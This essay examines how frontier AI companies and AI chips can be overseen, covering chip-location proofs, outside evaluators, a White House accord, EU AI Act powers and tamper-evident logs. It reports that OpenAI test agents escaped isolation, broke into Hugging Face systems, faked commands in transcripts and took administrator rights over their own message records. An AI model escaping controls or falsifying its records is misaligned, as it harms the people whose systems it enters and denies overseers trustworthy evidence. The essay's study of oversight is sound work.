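Better cryptography could satisfy some of the customers. If a chip could prove in zero knowledge that it was in a permitted country, without revealing the country, the building or the owner, the Commerce Department would no longer need its record of chip locations. Competitors could learn nothing about a data centre by stealing the results. But the department would still decide which countries were permitted and punish companies that broke the rule, so China would have as much reason to object as before.

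Those decisions can change quickly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a more capable chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. A change in policy could therefore make the same chip in the same Beijing data centre legal or illegal without affecting the accuracy of a location proof.

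The Commerce Department can also punish foreign companies without new proof. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them. Location evidence might give officials better grounds for such decisions, but it wouldn't determine how they use them. The department's agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said officials had followed proper procedure, but lawmakers criticized the Commerce Secretary for not acting sooner.

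A company that failed a check might struggle to prove the check wrong. The chip's signature shows that it replied, but only the server records how long the reply took. If the server's operator added 15 milliseconds to the recorded time, a data centre that had not moved its chips could appear to have smuggled them. The amendment would also apply existing export-control provisions that keep much of the information confidential and exempt most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of government agencies.

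### Sharing the servers, or sharing the rule

Joint administration could fix the timing problem. Singapore and the United States could each run a server near the data centre and time the same chip. A large difference between their results would prompt an investigation, so neither could easily frame a company alone. Singapore could also receive reports of failed checks first and send its own inspectors. It would then help check the evidence and act on it, although the United States could still stop chip sales to Singapore if it disliked the outcome.

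China couldn't agree to help run this rule, because the rule's purpose is to keep chips out of China. It would need a rule that applied to both countries. Each might register the chips in its large data centres, including those it made itself, and let servers run by both countries time the chips' replies. The Huizenga amendment doesn't apply equally to both, since it exempts chips inside the United States. Two-way checks would be easier for China to defend at home, and would give each government evidence about the other's computing power without exposing its models. But both would have to agree in advance on how many chips each could have and what would happen if one exceeded its limit.

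Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is a mixed precedent, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire them. If the United States and China ran a similar system for chips, each would be better protected from the other, but a data centre in Malaysia might have to satisfy two foreign governments instead of one. To change that, Malaysia would need a vote on the rules as well as a server that checks compliance with them.

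## Oversight of frontier AI companies in 2026

Checking where a company's chips are located doesn't show what the company does with them, and in 2026 outsiders could usually find out only if the company invited them to look. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in the company's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation controls in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI and from three outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access.

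### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the researchers worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own report the same day.

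The reviewers had unusually good access to the records. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. When the reviewers pointed out gaps in the first set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set.

But OpenAI chose which dates the reviewers could examine, and the agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and what it planned to change. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

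OpenAI let the reviewers describe the general terms of the review, but could redact anything else that wasn't already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the reviewers' private report to the company contained more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the reviewers on this, but the assurance at least comes from someone other than OpenAI.

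Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appeared, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American air-crash investigators. METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

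Even with full access, three people could not have read all the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and 1,300 of that length would take one person 65 working years. The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The model made errors that the reviewers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The reviewers found no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have caught one. They also had to oversee the AI that did their reading, which extends the recursive oversight problem.

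### Evaluators with desks

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

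Anthropic announced the terms of outside evaluator METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what it covered.

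These are better terms than the July reviewers had. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

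Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for relying on evaluators instead of publishing everything. Some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, so a few trusted people see it and share their evidence and conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, to limit leaks, the METR team keeps its work from METR colleagues on other projects, and Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals.

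In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a company of this size, and says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic and Amodei also use the comparison with banks, though Anthropic accepts that it isn't exact. A more important difference than team size is that bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank. METR can publish a warning, but only Anthropic can act on it, and Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily.

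Amodei wants the law to go further. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems can take over the work of improving themselves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposes a broad federal law that would override state laws. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and doubts that getting other companies to copy them would make up for the danger of racing to build more powerful systems.

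### A one-page accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring its models, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

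The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies will meet to set the standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

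Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, replied that several layers of audit should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The layers could help if they are independent of one another. An auditor who can reach the board directly may also get a warning past a manager who wants to suppress it. But the quoted text doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, so the public may never learn that the board ignored a warning.

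### What Brussels can demand

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a large-scale danger (a "systemic risk" in the Act), Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, without the company's invitation. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

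Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

These powers mainly protect the European market. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, so it may not cover an internal research model like the one behind most of July's attack. The Commission could order a company to withdraw a product from Europe, but it would have much less control over an experiment in a Californian data centre.

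### The four questions in 2026

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who sees the data | Who can check the checking | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's review | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions with the reviewers | Three reviewers, using records OpenAI supplied | Readers of a report that OpenAI could redact | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, in its terms with METR | Six METR employees, with some categories excluded | Readers of METR's reports, which can dispute redactions | Anthropic |
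| White House accord | The companies | Each company's internal team and its outside auditor | A committee of the company's board | The company and its board |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The Commission and experts it appoints | EU courts, if a company challenges a decision | The Commission |

In the first three arrangements, the developer helps write the rule and decides what to do about the result. Only the Commission can order a company to stop doing something, and it can choose the experts without any company's consent. In the other cases, the developer picks its examiners. The accord doesn't specify who pays them, but a company that hires an auditor would normally pay.

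None of the four arrangements requires privacy-preserving verification. OpenAI gave the July reviewers unredacted transcripts. Anthropic protects its secrets with confidentiality agreements, excluded categories and redactions. The accord's published commitments include no such method, and Article 92 allows for one but does not require it.

### Paying the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose she earns a fee *f* each year, expects to keep the client for *n* more years if she approves its system, and would lose the client if she didn't. If outsiders have a probability *q* of discovering that she approved a dangerous system, and discovery would cost her *L*, she profits from approving it when:

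*n* × *f* > *q* × *L*

If an auditor expects to earn a fee of $3 million a year for five more years, and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, only a loss of more than $150 million would deter her. Few small audit firms have that much to lose.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had their work rechecked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and it is easier to recheck a factory's emissions than an AI model's intentions. But the random assignment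 and central fund would be easy to copy, for example by charging every large developer a levy.

METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI for the July review. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

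However, an unpaid evaluator still needs access, which the developer can withhold next time. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They stand by their conclusions and have a good reason for their caution, since a harsh report that ended all access might leave the public knowing less. But a developer can benefit from that caution without paying anyone. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure, because METR could publish a harsh report and still return after the next incident.

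### Choosing the overseers

Public appointment solves the payment problem but creates another. After the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

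If one president can appoint and dismiss all ten members, the committee will find it hard to examine systems that he wants the government to use. Davidson and colleagues listed heads of state among the people most likely to misuse advanced AI to take power, so this is the case an overseer most needs to handle. Fixed terms would help. If two seats became vacant each year and a president could fill only those, he would need three years to appoint six of the ten members. A legislature could also reserve seats for the opposition.

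The Commission is further from American politics, but it has its own conflict because it appoints the experts, judges their findings and imposes the penalty. European governments that wanted to attract AI companies, or feared American trade retaliation, could press it to treat a developer leniently. A company can ask the courts to overturn a penalty, but a citizen who thinks the Commission has been too lenient would find it much harder to bring a case.

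### When a certificate protects the developer

State legislators have tried to build a market for outside checks. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The draft illustrates a bargain that legislators could offer developers, though later versions of a bill can differ greatly.

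Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful, and a certificate that strongly protected them from liability would weaken that reason. Suppose a $10 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. It would save $20 million in expected damages, so a developer that had to pay those damages should take the precaution. If a certificate protected the developer completely, the developer would have a financial reason to take the precaution only if the certifier required it. Certifiers would also have to compete for developers' business, and developers would probably prefer an undemanding certifier.

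The bill's supporters can reply that protection persuades developers to submit to checks they could otherwise refuse. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, when a developer may be unable to pay for all of it, whereas a certifier can demand changes beforehand. These are reasonable arguments for a limited benefit, such as treating a certificate as evidence of care, which an injured person could rebut by showing that the developer hid test results or ignored a known danger. They support complete protection only weakly, because injured people would lose their claim without any say in choosing the certifier.

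The attorney general would have had the power to designate certifiers, so the scheme also depended on one official's willingness to reject weak ones. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required auditors to enrol on a public state register and given people a way to report misconduct. A register would help the public identify auditors who repeatedly approved bad systems, but it wouldn't change who hired them.

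Anthropic has backed transparency bills, including SB 53 in California and SB 315 in Illinois, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, has since argued that transparency isn't enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wants qualified third parties to test models for risks in four areas, including biological weapons and loss of control, and a government agency to have the power to block or recall dangerous models.

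### Why nobody used the tools

Immature technology is part of the explanation. By their last visit to OpenAI, the reviewers' AI assistants could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At the speed Solberg reported for Sable, a single processor would need about 105 days to prove one minute of work at that rate, even with a model of only 32 billion parameters. A compliance proof also needs a precise claim, and the reviewers did not know in advance what they would find.

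There was also no time to design a new system for the investigation, because the first visit began eight days after OpenAI's first public statement about the incident. But OpenAI could have installed some of the simpler tools years earlier.

Much of the difficulty had little to do with privacy. OpenAI was willing to show three outsiders its agents' private reasoning, and better cryptography wouldn't have given them the right to ask about OpenAI's safeguards or require changes. Secrecy was a bigger obstacle to publication. A person familiar with the negotiations over embedded evaluators told Reuters that information companies regard as valuable intellectual property can also be important for assessing risk, which leads to disputes and redactions.

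Cryptographic tools could make those disputes less damaging. METR could publish a commitment to its full report alongside the redacted version. If a court or legislature later obtained the full text, anyone could check that nobody had altered it. When OpenAI removed a number to protect its business, it could sometimes prove that the number lay within a range that mattered for safety. Under the White House accord, auditors could publish commitments to the reports they gave each board, so directors couldn't claim after an accident that they had received a milder warning.

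A more basic weakness of the July records was that the agents might have altered them. Some agents had found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small-scale fakes of this kind. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held their messages by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages, but they couldn't rule it out.

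A chain of hashes would make later changes detectable. Each time the system records an event *e*ₜ, it hashes the event together with the previous hash:

*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ)

Changing an old log entry changes every hash after it. If OpenAI had sent the latest hash to METR every hour, an agent that edited Monday's log on Friday could not have hidden the edit without also changing METR's copy. The method would not expose an entry that was false when the system first recorded it, so the recorder would have to run somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

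Commitments could also help reviewers check whether they had the right records. OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the agents' main message board. If it had committed to a complete list of its test runs, recording each one as it began, the reviewers could have drawn their own random sample from the runs the search left out. If 1 per cent of those runs had been relevant, a sample of 500 would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

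A secure enclave could have let the reviewers read OpenAI's transcripts with a less compromised model than GPT-5.6 Sol. They might have preferred another developer's model, but OpenAI would hardly send its transcripts to a rival, and the rival wouldn't hand over its weights. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have already done a trial run of a similar exchange, putting a model and secret test questions inside one enclave. The Commission could use the same method to test a model with confidential questions under Article 92, without taking possession of the weights.

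These improvements would mostly strengthen the evidence. They would do little to reduce an evaluator's fear of losing access or to stop a board from ignoring an accurate report. Someone would still need the authority to stop a dangerous system, and the agency Amodei wants would have it. Enclaves and proofs could let that agency do its work without holding the companies' secrets, which would make it a less attractive target for spies. But the agency could still block a model because its developer had offended the president, and the developer would then need a court willing to overrule the agency.
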